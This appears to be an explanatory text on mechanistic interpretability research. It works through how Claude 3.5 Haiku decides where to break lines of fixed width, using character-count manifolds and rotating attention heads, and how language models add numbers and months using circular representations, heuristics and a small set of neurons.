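Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the attention heads that count characters from the previous newline also attend to @@, which marks positions in files that record code changes. They predicted that inserting @@ into ordinary prose would disrupt the model's line breaks, and it did.

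However, any odd insertion might make a model fail, so the researchers also tried 180 different pairs of characters. They measured how far each pair drew the heads' attention away from the newline, so they could check the proposed cause as well as the outcome. Hu and colleagues ask for predictions this detailed, including which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

The prediction also tests only the part of an explanation that it depends on. The @@ result depends on which heads do the counting and where they start counting from. It would be the same whether the model later compares the count with the line width by a rotation or by some other operation. To test the rotation in this way, a researcher would need an input on which a rotation would fail but the other candidate operations would not.

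## Worked example: how a model decides when to break a line

Many emails, court rulings and source files have a fixed maximum line width. A language model trained on such text predicts it better if it can detect when a line is nearly full. A person can see this, but the model receives only token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token contains.

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped 200 passages of prose at widths from 20 to 140 characters. By the third line of a passage, Claude 3.5 Haiku was predicting newlines in the right places with high probability. An earlier study grouped the skills of a much smaller model, with 70 million parameters, and predicting newlines in fixed-width text formed one of the 400 largest groups.

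### The "aluminum" prompt

The study's main example is a text with a limit of 50 characters per line, which stops after the words "also called". The unfinished line has 42 characters, so eight remain. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. The model predicts a newline with a probability of 0.79. In a matching prompt, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model writes it.

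The prompt does not state the maximum line width. The two complete lines hold 49 and 47 characters, so the width must be at least 49. The word after each newline did not fit on the line before it, which gives a rough upper bound. A program for this task would estimate the width, subtract the number of characters in the current line, and compare the result with the length of the next word.

The researchers' early probes had failed partly because they did not distinguish the position in the line from the line's width. The attribution graph showed separate groups of features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line. Both fed features for the distance to the edge, which combined with features for the planned word "aluminum" to activate features that predict a newline. The researchers also traced which features drove attention to the earlier newline. The most important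 feature on the newline token represented a previous line of 40–60 characters, and its counterpart on the current token represented a current character count of 35–50.

### Ten features for one number

Two count features were active on the word "called", one that responds to roughly 35–55 characters and one that responds to roughly 45–65. Gurnee and colleagues found the rest of the family from response curves on their rewrapped prose. Ten features had smooth curves that varied strongly with the count. Their ranges overlap, so most counts activate two features, and the ranges widen as the count rises.

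The relative strengths of neighbouring features carry more information about the character count than either feature does alone. Suppose one feature peaks at 45 characters and the next at 55. If the first is strong and the second weak, the count is close to 45, and if they are equally strong, it is close to 50. Place cells in mouse brains work similarly, with each cell active in a particular part of the animal's surroundings.

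The family of features might still be a product of the dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues compared three dictionaries of different sizes and found features with very similar ranges in each, which suggests that the number of features, ten, is not arbitrary. They also found some splitting. Three features covered the same range of about 20–45 characters, but one was active at every line width, one was more active on long lines, and one was more active near the edge.

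*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a dictionary to represent a curve. A small, fixed group of features can be active at every point on the curve, or many features can each cover one stretch of it, which the paper calls tiling. Haiku's count features tile, but feature families in other models can be messier. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found a mixture of the two, spread over many more features than the curves have dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that were active every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade.

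Gurnee and colleagues could assemble their family of features only because they had a script that computed the true count at every token, and they called for methods that would find such groups without labels. Bhalla and colleagues tried one that estimates a coupling between every pair of features, after accounting for how often each is active and for the influence of the other features. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. Features that tile a curve should have strong couplings, either positive or negative. On Llama, the method recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The method is less reliable when a feature responds to several unrelated things, and Bhalla and colleagues call it a workaround.

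### A curve in six dimensions

The count can also be described without features. For each count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's residual stream in an early layer. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance among these 150 averages. The averages trace a helix-like curve in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the other three.

When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten count features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. The features therefore mark positions along the curve, and the model's activations pass smoothly from one to the next.

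This curve is a feature manifold. Olah (2024), in *What is a Linear Representation?*, proposed that every point on such a manifold defines a direction. Moving outwards along a direction makes the feature more intense, while turning towards another direction changes its meaning. Olah suspected that models would bend these curves more than the underlying quantity seems to require, and warned that later principal components might be essential even when they look like noise. The count curve fits this suspicion because it bends, even though a number that only goes up and down could in principle lie on a straight line.

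The early layers contain only a rough count. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to choose among the 150 values, and the probes were typically off by about five characters. That error is too large for the "aluminum" prompt, where the word and its full stop exceed the limit by only two characters. Later layers separate neighbouring counts more sharply.

### Why the curve ripples

The model has to keep similar counts close together and different counts apart. With 150 dimensions, it could make each count's vector similar to those of neighbouring counts and at right angles to all the others. Six dimensions are too few for this, and the best compromise has a side effect.

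Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with points on a circle that they compress into five dimensions. A simplified version gives the point at angle θ the vector

v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

It has length one, and contains a constant, a wave that goes round once and a wave that goes round twice. The cosine similarity of two points separated by an angle Δ is

similarity = (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

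| Separation | Five dimensions | Plain circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 72° | 0 | 0.31 |
| 108° | −0.25 | −0.31 |
| 144° | 0 | −0.81 |
| 180° | 0.2 | −1 |

With the second wave, similarity falls to zero sooner, so the model can distinguish nearby points more easily. But similarity then goes below zero and rises again, which the study calls *ringing*. The curve has ripples when drawn in three dimensions. The same pattern appeared in Haiku's average activations, in the probes, and in the directions of the count features. Waves also describe the real curve well. They explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which are the best possible choice by that measure.

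In a simulation, the researchers placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the rest. The points settled into the same rippled curve, although the simulation had no waves built into it. Ripples therefore seem to result from packing many ordered values into a few dimensions.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give another explanation in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They studied word embeddings, vectors learned from how often words occur near each other. How often two months or two years are mentioned near each other depends mainly on the time between them. They proved that in such cases the vectors follow waves. The slowest waves form a loop or arc, and the faster ones form ripples. The predicted shapes closely matched those they found in large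 language models.

This theory less clearly covers character counts, because a count is not a property of the word. "Called" can end at any position in a line, whereas "January" always refers to the same month. The two explanations are also compatible, since one concerns the number of dimensions available and the other the text. Both predict waves, so finding them in Haiku doesn't show which is right.

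### Rotating one curve onto the other

The model stores the line width on newline tokens, where a second family of features tiles a second curve. It stores the character count on the current token, so comparing the two requires an attention head.

Gurnee and colleagues used the attribution graph to find a *boundary head*, a head that activates the features for an approaching edge. They compared the probes for counts and widths before and after multiplying them by the head's query and key matrices. Before, the probe for each count was most similar to the probe for the same width, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. Afterwards, it reached almost 1, and each count matched a width slightly larger than itself. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this structure.

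A small example shows why this detects the edge. Suppose the model places both quantities on a circle, at 10° per character, and no line is longer than 30 characters. A count of 9 is at 90°, which is the point (0, 1). A width of 12 is at 120°, which is (−0.5, 0.87). The head rotates every count by 30°, the equivalent of three characters:

rotated count = (0.87x − 0.5y, 0.5x + 0.87y)

This moves the count of 9 to (−0.5, 0.87), exactly where the width of 12 is. Their dot product is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. For other counts on the same line, the results are:

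| Count | Characters remaining | Rotated count | Dot product with width 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | (0.87, 0.5) | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 |
| 6 | 6 | (0, 1) | 0.87 |
| 9 | 3 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | (−0.87, 0.5) | 0.87 |

The score peaks when three characters remain. On a line of width 24, the same rotation gives a peak at a count of 21. In general,

score = cos(10° × (width − count − 3))

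The score depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so one fixed matrix works for lines of any width. As the score rises, the head attends more to the newline and copies more information from it to the current token. Later features can then use that information to detect that the line is nearly full.

The count and the width start out in largely different directions, so the real head has to bring them into a common set of directions as well as shift one along the other. The shift is also harder on a rippled curve than on a circle. In the five-dimensional example above, moving every point forward by 30° means rotating the first wave by 30° and the second by 60°. A single matrix can do this, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that for most strongly twisted curves, including those in their simulation, no matrix slides the curve along itself. The model's curve therefore has a shape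 that suits this operation.

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of vectors, which also affect attention, and the researchers calculated it for probes rather than real activations. But on text, the boundary heads' attention to the newline did peak at particular distances from the edge, as the researchers had predicted from the heads' weights.

### Why one dimension is not enough

Suppose the model instead stored the count as a single number along one direction, and the width as a single number along another. A head's matrices can stretch these directions or turn them, but the dot product is always

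score = constant × count × width

On a line of width 12, counts of 3, 9 and 12 would give scores proportional to 36, 108 and 144. The score rises steadily with the count instead of peaking near the edge. A count of 6 on a line of width 24 also gives 144, the same as a full line of width 12, although 18 characters remain. Adding constants to the two numbers doesn't help, because the score is still linear in the count.

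This argument applies only to attention scores. A head could copy the width to the current token, and the model could then subtract one number from the other. Gurnee and colleagues also object that a single direction gives poor resolution, which is a problem for this design too. The model would need a gap between 41 and 42 large enough to survive noise, and repeating that gap 150 times would make the vectors for long lines enormous. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, which removes most differences in vector length. On a curve, vectors can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions.

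### Several heads with different offsets

In the circle example, the score is 0.87 both when six characters remain and when none do. A second head could separate these cases. If it rotates the counts by 60° instead of 30°, its score peaks when six characters remain:

| Characters remaining | Head with offset 3 | Head with offset 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 1 |

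Gurnee and colleagues describe three boundary heads in one layer of the model, each with a different offset. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 and again between 15 and 20. The second head's output changes most between 5 and 15, and the third's between 10 and 20. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but their sum traces a curve with evenly spaced values. Two principal components account for 92% of the variance in how the model represents the number of remaining characters.

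After finding one boundary head, the researchers predicted there would be others, because a single head could not produce a curved output. They later found sets of about three heads in several layers.

### Deciding whether the word fits

About a third of the way through the model, the features for an approaching edge are active whatever the next word is. Later features take the word's length into account. In the graph for the "aluminum" prompt, the most influential feature is active when the next word would push the line past its limit. This feature raises the score for a newline and lowers the score for "aluminum". Its two largest inputs are a "say aluminum" feature and an edge feature. Other features do the reverse when a word will only just fit, raising the word's score and lowering the newline's.

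To find the operation behind these features, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations near the end of the model for each number of remaining characters and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two quantities lie in subspaces nearly at right angles to each other. This makes the comparison easy. As a simplified picture, put the remaining characters on a horizontal axis and the length of the next word on a vertical one. The "aluminum" prompt is at (8, 10) and the "tin" prompt, counting its space, is at (8, 4). A straight line drawn where the two numbers are equal separates words that fit from words that don't, so the model needs only a weighted sum and a threshold:

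break the line if length − remaining > 0

The researchers took the plane that separated the averages and applied it to individual tokens. It achieved an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a randomly chosen token followed by a newline scores higher than a randomly chosen token that isn't. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and some from cases where the model predicts the wrong word.

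The evidence for this step is weaker than for the rotation. The AUC shows that the information is present in a convenient form, but the study intervened on the character count and the number of remaining characters, not on the final plane. Gurnee and colleagues also think the plane can't be the whole mechanism.

The researchers ruled out the possibility that the model takes the probability of every word that is too long and transfers it to the newline, leaving the probabilities of shorter words unchanged. They compared the model's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines, and the two differed too much for this explanation to be right.

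### How the early heads count

Counting characters is the most complicated part of the mechanism. The vector that the model looks up for each token already reflects the token's length in characters. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these vectors into a running total. MLPs also contribute, but attention has about four times as much effect on the count, so the researchers left the MLPs out of their analysis.

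Gurnee and colleagues first describe how a single head could count. It gives a fixed share of its attention, say 5%, to each token since the last newline, and the rest to the newline itself. The newline contributes nothing to the output, and every other token contributes a vector in the same direction with a length equal to its number of characters. After tokens of 4, 6 and 5 characters, the output has length

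0.05 × (4 + 6 + 5) = 0.75

This head would have no attention left to assign after 20 tokens, and its output would always lie on a straight line. Several heads together can avoid both limits. For example, one head's output could grow along one direction for the first 20 characters of a line and then stay constant, while another's grows along a second direction for the next 20. The sum of their outputs would move along the first direction and then the second, tracing a path with a bend in it.

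Roughly speaking, each head in Haiku's first layer attends only to the newline for the first few tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads make this switch at different points. One head attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which it pushes the estimate towards 5–20 characters and away from 30–80. Once it stops attending to the newline entirely, it defaults to about 40 characters, which is reasonable for a line of around eight tokens with about five characters each. It then lowers the estimate for attended tokens of fewer than four characters and raises it for those of five or more.

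Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding second-layer heads, for a total of 11, raises this to 0.97. The second-layer heads make similar adjustments, but they can also use the first layer's estimate, so their own outputs are already curved.

A partly different set of heads measures the line width on newline tokens. The researchers think this is necessary because a head that attends to the last newline by default needs another rule when the current token is itself a newline.

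### Changing the count inside the model

To check that the model uses these curves, Gurnee and colleagues used the ablation described earlier, in which removing the character-count subspace harmed the prediction of newlines and little else. Removing the two-dimensional subspace for remaining characters also harmed predictions only where a newline came next.

The researchers then replaced the 42 in the "aluminum" prompt with a range of other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. They only needed to change the six dimensions of the count subspace, not the rest of the average activation. Substituting different values for the remaining characters on the last token also raised or lowered the newline's probability.

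These substitutions show that the model breaks lines according to the count and the distance to the edge. They are weaker evidence of how it computes the distance from the count, because a model that subtracted the count from the width by some other method would respond in much the same way. The evidence for the rotation comes from the head's weights and its measured attention.

### The "@@" test

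In the last test, Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@, a marker used in records of code changes, into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. A model might reasonably restart its count at this marker. The counting heads attended to @@ as well as to the earlier newline, and the model no longer predicted a newline as it had before.

Of the 180 character pairs tested in the same two positions, half repeated one character. Most pairs lowered the newline's probability moderately and left it as the top prediction. Repeated characters were no more disruptive than mixed ones. A few pairs, including @@, >>, }} and ||, were much more disruptive. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

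Nearly all the harmful pairs are common in code, so another possible explanation is that they lead the model to treat the passage as code, where prose wrapped at a fixed width is less likely. The shift in attention could then be a side effect.

A further experiment makes this less likely. The researchers asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, and inserting @@ could change its answer. If the text after the @@ was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative, regardless of the order of the options. This would be expected if the model measures from the @@, but a general impression that the text is code would not explain it.

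### What the study leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues only partly explain how the model estimates the line width. A prompt usually contains several earlier lines of slightly different lengths, and the researchers do not know how the model combines these lengths. It might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. For the "aluminum" prompt, with lines of 49 and 47 characters, the longest line would be a better guide to the true limit of 50. The researchers also don't explain what the model does when the width changes partway through a document.

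The explanation is also incomplete for words that consist of several tokens. The final comparison uses the length of the next token, but a line should break if the whole word is too long, even if its first token would fit. The model must therefore have some information about the rest of the word before writing it. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the final decision involves more than the separating plane. They also did not study how the model handles several plausible next words of different lengths, how it allows for errors in its own count, or special cases such as links and footnotes.

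The choice of "aluminum" as the next word is outside the geometric account altogether. For that, the researchers relied on features alone.

All of this describes one closed model, although T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar count features in open models, usually in later layers than in Haiku.

### The complexity tax

Features and curves describe the same activity in Haiku. The model's character count can be read from the position on the curve or, apart from reconstruction error, from the strengths of the ten count features. A boundary head can also be described as a set of connections, one for each pair of a count feature and a width feature. If there were ten width features as well, each head would have 100 connections, and three heads would have 300. The geometric description replaces each head's 100 connections with a rotation and an offset.

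The shorter description also explains why one head works at every line width, why the model needs several heads, and why the count has more than one dimension. A list of connections would contain the same facts, but a reader would have to notice the pattern among the connections to see them.

Gurnee and colleagues present their result as proof that a simpler account existed in this case, not as a general method for finding one. They consider the feature description true, and think that getting any true description of a model's computation is a real achievement. But stopping there would have meant understanding the model "in a needlessly complicated way".

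## Worked example: how models add numbers and count months

In line breaking, attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku compare two quantities by rotating one curve onto another. Researchers have also proposed that language models add by rotation. The best evidence comes from a small network trained only on addition, and later studies have examined whether large models use the same method.

### Adding on a circle

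In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where answers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised them, but needed about 10,000 passes through the training data before it could answer the other pairs. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

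The trained network places each number on a circle and adds by rotation. Suppose a is at angle A and b is at angle B. The point for a is (cos A, sin A), and rotating it by B moves it to angle A + B. A rotation by B moves (1, 0) to (cos B, sin B) and (0, 1) to (−sin B, cos B). Since the point for a is cos A times (1, 0) plus sin A times (0, 1), the rotation moves it to

cos A × (cos B, sin B) + sin A × (−sin B, cos B)

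This is also the point at angle A + B, so its coordinates give two identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = cos A sin B + sin A cos B

A network that stores the cosine and sine of each number can therefore add the angles with four multiplications, one subtraction and one addition.

A clock with 12 hours makes a smaller example than 113. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300°, the point (0.5, −0.87), and 5 is at 150°, the point (−0.87, 0.5). To add them:

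cos(A + B) = 0.5 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.5 = 0

sin(A + B) = 0.5 × 0.5 + (−0.87) × (−0.87) = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The result, (0, 1), is at 90°, which is 3 o'clock.

To choose an answer, the network takes the dot product of this result with each candidate's point. The candidate 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 each score 0.87. A second circle that turns faster widens this narrow margin. If each hour moves the point by 150° on the second circle, 2 and 4 each score −0.87 there, for a total of 0. The total for 3 is 2, and its closest competitors are now 1 and 5, with a total of 1 each.

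Nanda and colleagues' network uses five such circles, and on one of them each step is about 45°. To check that the network uses the identities, the researchers examined a direction in the MLP's activity that should represent cos(A + B) for this circle. The activity along it was close to 44.6 cos A cos B − 43.6 sin A sin B. The identity requires the two weights to be equal, and they nearly are. A single term proportional to cos(A + B) explained 93.2% of the variance along that direction.

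The network's output also depended on the circles. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the best-fitting sum of five waves, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Few later studies of larger models have matched their evidence for the variables, the operation and the effect on the output. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in a small image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

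Small networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime also use circles, but this was not obvious at first. Earlier analyses found that the networks used all the frequencies at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. The fifth power of 3 is 5 modulo 7, and so is 2 × 6 = 12. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network needs only a few frequencies, and it multiplies by adding on a circle.

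Circular representations don't suit every task. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) forced a network's internal vectors to have a fixed length, so that only their directions could carry information. Networks with this constraint learned modular addition without a memorising phase. But when they had to combine reorderings of five objects, where the result depends on which reordering comes first, they memorised the training examples and never generalised.

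### The helix account

A language model learns addition from ordinary text, and its answers don't wrap around to 0 at 113. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama answered 98.0% correctly, and the other two about 80%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that these models represent a number n with nine values. One is n itself, and the other eight are a cosine and a sine for each of four circles, with *periods* of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period is the number of steps in a full turn, so numbers that end in the same digit share a point on the circle of period 10. They call the whole structure a helix, the shape made by combining a circle with a straight line.

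To test the helix in GPT-J, they fitted its nine values to the model's activations and patched the fitted version of one number into a prompt that contained another. At the best layer, this raised the score of the answer for the patched-in number by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. Nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result does not come just from having nine adjustable values.

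The activations on the last token, where the model produces its answer, fit a helix for the sum. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, bring the two numbers to this token. MLPs in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the small network's rotation, which researchers call the "Clock" algorithm. But their evidence mainly concerns how the models represent numbers before and after the addition. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the trigonometric identities inside the model, and other procedures also begin and end with circles. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found one such procedure, the "Pizza" algorithm, in some small transformers trained on modular addition. These networks add the two points together without rotating either. The sum lies in the direction midway between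 the two points, at half of A + B (or directly opposite), and the MLP then has to double the angle.

The account is also less complete for Llama, where the helix for the sum had a smaller effect than in the other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated neurons are the cause. On three of five other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than principal components, so the models may represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

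### Heuristics and lookup tables

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and reached a different conclusion. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and later layer were enough for arithmetic. Many of them respond to simple patterns. When the model completes "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others may be because the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of some answers, and together they raise the score of 158 the most. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a general algorithm nor memorisation of individual sums.

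They assigned 91% of the important neurons to one or more types of heuristic. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts that type applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and generally lowered it less on other prompts. The loss was only partial because several heuristics support each answer. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the heuristics that applied to each prompt, brought accuracy close to zero.

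The 91% figure depends on the researchers' choices. They drew up the list of types after looking at the neurons, and counted a neuron as a match if enough of the prompts that activated it fitted the type, with a threshold of 0.6. They also only partly explained the model's mistakes. Prompts the model got wrong had more matching heuristics than the others, though the researchers had suspected they would have too few. On those prompts, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

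Anthropic's researchers used transcoder features to describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. Ameisen and colleagues sorted these features by role. Add-function features depend on one of the numbers, lookup-table features depend on both numbers, and sum features depend on the result. The features also differ in precision, with some tracking the last digit and others a range. Lindsey and colleagues found a lookup-table feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, a feature like this supplies the last digit. If other features place the total in the nineties, the only possible answer is 95.

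### How far the accounts conflict

The lookup-table feature is a special case of addition on a circle. With a period of 10, each step is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the angle for 5. A full set of such features, one for each pair of last digits, would give the same answers as the rotation.

Many of the heuristics also fit the circles. A neuron that responds to even numbers depends on a number's position on the circle of period 2, and a neuron that responds to a range covers a stretch of a slower circle or of the straight line. The two studies examined the same neurons at different stages. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to a neuron's nonlinear function in GPT-J and found smooth waves. Replacing the real inputs of the most important neurons with these modelled values kept roughly 75% of the performance. Nikankin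 and colleagues classified the function's output. A function that suppresses the low parts of a wave leaves separate patches of activity, which look like rules about ranges and remainders.

The accounts differ on whether the pieces form a general rule. A table can have missing or wrong entries for some pairs of digits and still be right for others. A rotation applies to every pair in the same way, so an error in the angle would shift all the answers. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use these waves for addition but call that account "only a partial view". They also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

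The form of the description also depends on the units used. Sparse dictionaries tend to contain features that are active on few inputs, so they may split a smooth rule into pieces that look like entries in a table. To find out which operation a model uses, researchers need a case where the candidate operations predict different answers, such as a question about months.

### Why months suggest a rotation

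In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find circular arrangements of months in model activations. They grouped features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along pairs of principal components. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the plots for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and those for another showed the months in the same way. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century. The researchers intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that models use these circles to answer questions such as which month is six months after August.

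The obvious way to use such a circle is to rotate around it. With 12 months, each step is 30°, so August, the eighth month, is at 240°. Adding six months is a half turn, which ends at 60°, or February. This would be the small network's algorithm with 12 in place of 113.

In May 2026, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues reported in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B instead finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February in later layers. It adds these numbers with the same neurons it uses for "6 + 8 =".

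The model's mistakes are evidence against a rotation, for which going past December should be no harder than any other step. The researchers asked Llama about every month with offsets from 1 to 24 months. It was always right when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but only 55.0% of the time when the sum was higher. Long offsets don't fully explain the errors, because overall accuracy was still only 81.9% with offsets of 12 months or less, which works out at about 67% for the questions that go past December.

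Feucht and colleagues then looked for where the model combines the month with the offset. They used distributed alignment search, described earlier, to find a subspace for each on the last token. They could then swap in values from another prompt. For example, putting the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps worked in 93.4% of test pairs for the month and 97.5% for the offset. After that MLP, the success rate for the month dropped by about 80 percentage points, but swapping the whole answer now worked 85.2% of the time. Much of the combining therefore happens in the layer 18 MLP.

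If the model added months by rotating the starting month around a circle of 12, the answer should lie on such a circle once the model has combined its inputs. The researchers found the circle at the starting month's token in many successive layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find one for the answer until layers 22–25, well after that point.

### The phases of 14

At layer 18, the sum lies on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. To find a number's angle, or *phase*, on one of them, divide it by the period and multiply the remainder by the size of a step. With a period of 5, for example, a step is 72°, and 14 leaves a remainder of 4, so its phase is 288°. Adding the phases of 6 and 8 gives the same result:

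| Period | Step | Phase of 6 | Phase of 8 (August) | Phase of 14 | Phase of 2 (February) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 216° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 288° | 504° − 360° = 144° | 72° |

The numbers 14 and 2 would be the same point on a circle of 12 months. They are far apart on the circles of 5 and 10, so a researcher can tell whether the model has stored the sum (14) or the month (2).

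These three circles give only the last digit, so 4 and 14 have the same phases. A slower circle with a period of 20 separates them. Each step on it is 18°, so 4 is at 72° and 14 is at 252°.

The circle of 10 contains all the information in the circles of 2 and 5, but adding those circles separates the correct answer more clearly from its neighbours. Suppose the answer is 14 and the model compares candidates by dot product. On the circle of 10, 13 and 15 each score 0.81, close to the 1 that 14 scores. They also each score 0.31 on the circle of 5 and −1 on the circle of 2, so each totals 0.12, compared with 3 for 14. Feucht and colleagues found two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even. When they removed only these two, the model gave less probability to the correct answer and more to its neighbours.

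### Swaps between months and plain sums

The most direct test transfers the result from one kind of question to the other. Feucht and colleagues ran the model on "6 + 8 =", took its layer 18 activation in the subspace that both tasks use for their answers, and put it into the model's run on a question about months. If the model converts sums to months in later layers, it should answer "February" regardless of the original question. It gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly.

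They also swapped activations in the other direction, from month questions into plain addition prompts. For example, the activation from "six months after August" should make an addition prompt produce 14. This worked in more than 60% of cases, counting those where the model's top answer was 100 too high. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but after the swap they led to 3 and 15 respectively. The model never answered with the name of a month.

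The answers that were 100 too high probably occurred because all six periods divide exactly into 100, which gives 14 and 114 the same phase on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not need to represent hundreds when it counts months, because the sums are always small. If so, the swap would supply no hundreds digit to the addition prompt.

These swaps also showed where some mistakes arise. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, for example, where the correct sum is 30 and the answer is June. Across the month questions the model answered incorrectly, the swap produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly and must have made its mistake when converting the sum to a month.

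Without the plain sums, the researchers could easily have misread their search result as evidence that the subspace stores the answer month, such as February. They had searched for a subspace that transferred the answer month between questions, and the one they found did so 85.2% of the time. But any swap between two month questions would give the same result if the subspace stored 14, because later layers would convert 14 to February. Distinguishing the two interpretations requires a prompt with no conversion step, such as a plain sum.

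### Steering with probes trained on sums

The swaps show that the model has a number at layer 18, but they transfer the whole answer subspace. To test the circles themselves, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums. For each period T, one probe estimated the cosine of the sum's phase from the activation and another estimated the sine. They used these to change the phases on questions about months:

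new cosine and sine = α × r × (cos(360° × n′/T), sin(360° × n′/T))

Here n′ is the sum the researchers wanted the model to use, r is the original distance from the centre of the circle, and α is a scaling factor. For "four months after March", the original sum is 7, so the answer is July. Setting n′ to 6 should change the answer to June.

The probability moved to the intended month, on average across all the questions. The probes' training data contained no months, so the probes could not have learned anything specific to the calendar. The result is good evidence that the model uses the same circles for months as for plain sums.

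However, the researchers had to use α = 10, which placed the new point ten times as far from the centre as the original. They take this as a sign that the circles at layer 18 may not fully override what later layers compute. The model could also hold the sum somewhere the probes do not reach. Even at this strength, steering worked for most target months on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

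### The 28 neurons

To find the neurons that perform the addition, Feucht and colleagues compared the output vector of each neuron in layer 18 with the subspace for the answer to a plain sum. They kept those with more than 40% of their length inside it. This left 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Months, weekdays and hours each use a subset of them, apart from one additional neuron for hours. The table shows how accuracy changed when the researchers intervened on these neurons:

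| Change to the MLP in layer 18 | Plain sums | Months, offsets 1–12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| Remove all neurons except the 28 | 86.4% | 77.8% |
| Remove the 28 | 24.1% | 36.8% |
| Reverse the sign of the 28 | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| Guessing | 0.5% | 8.3% |

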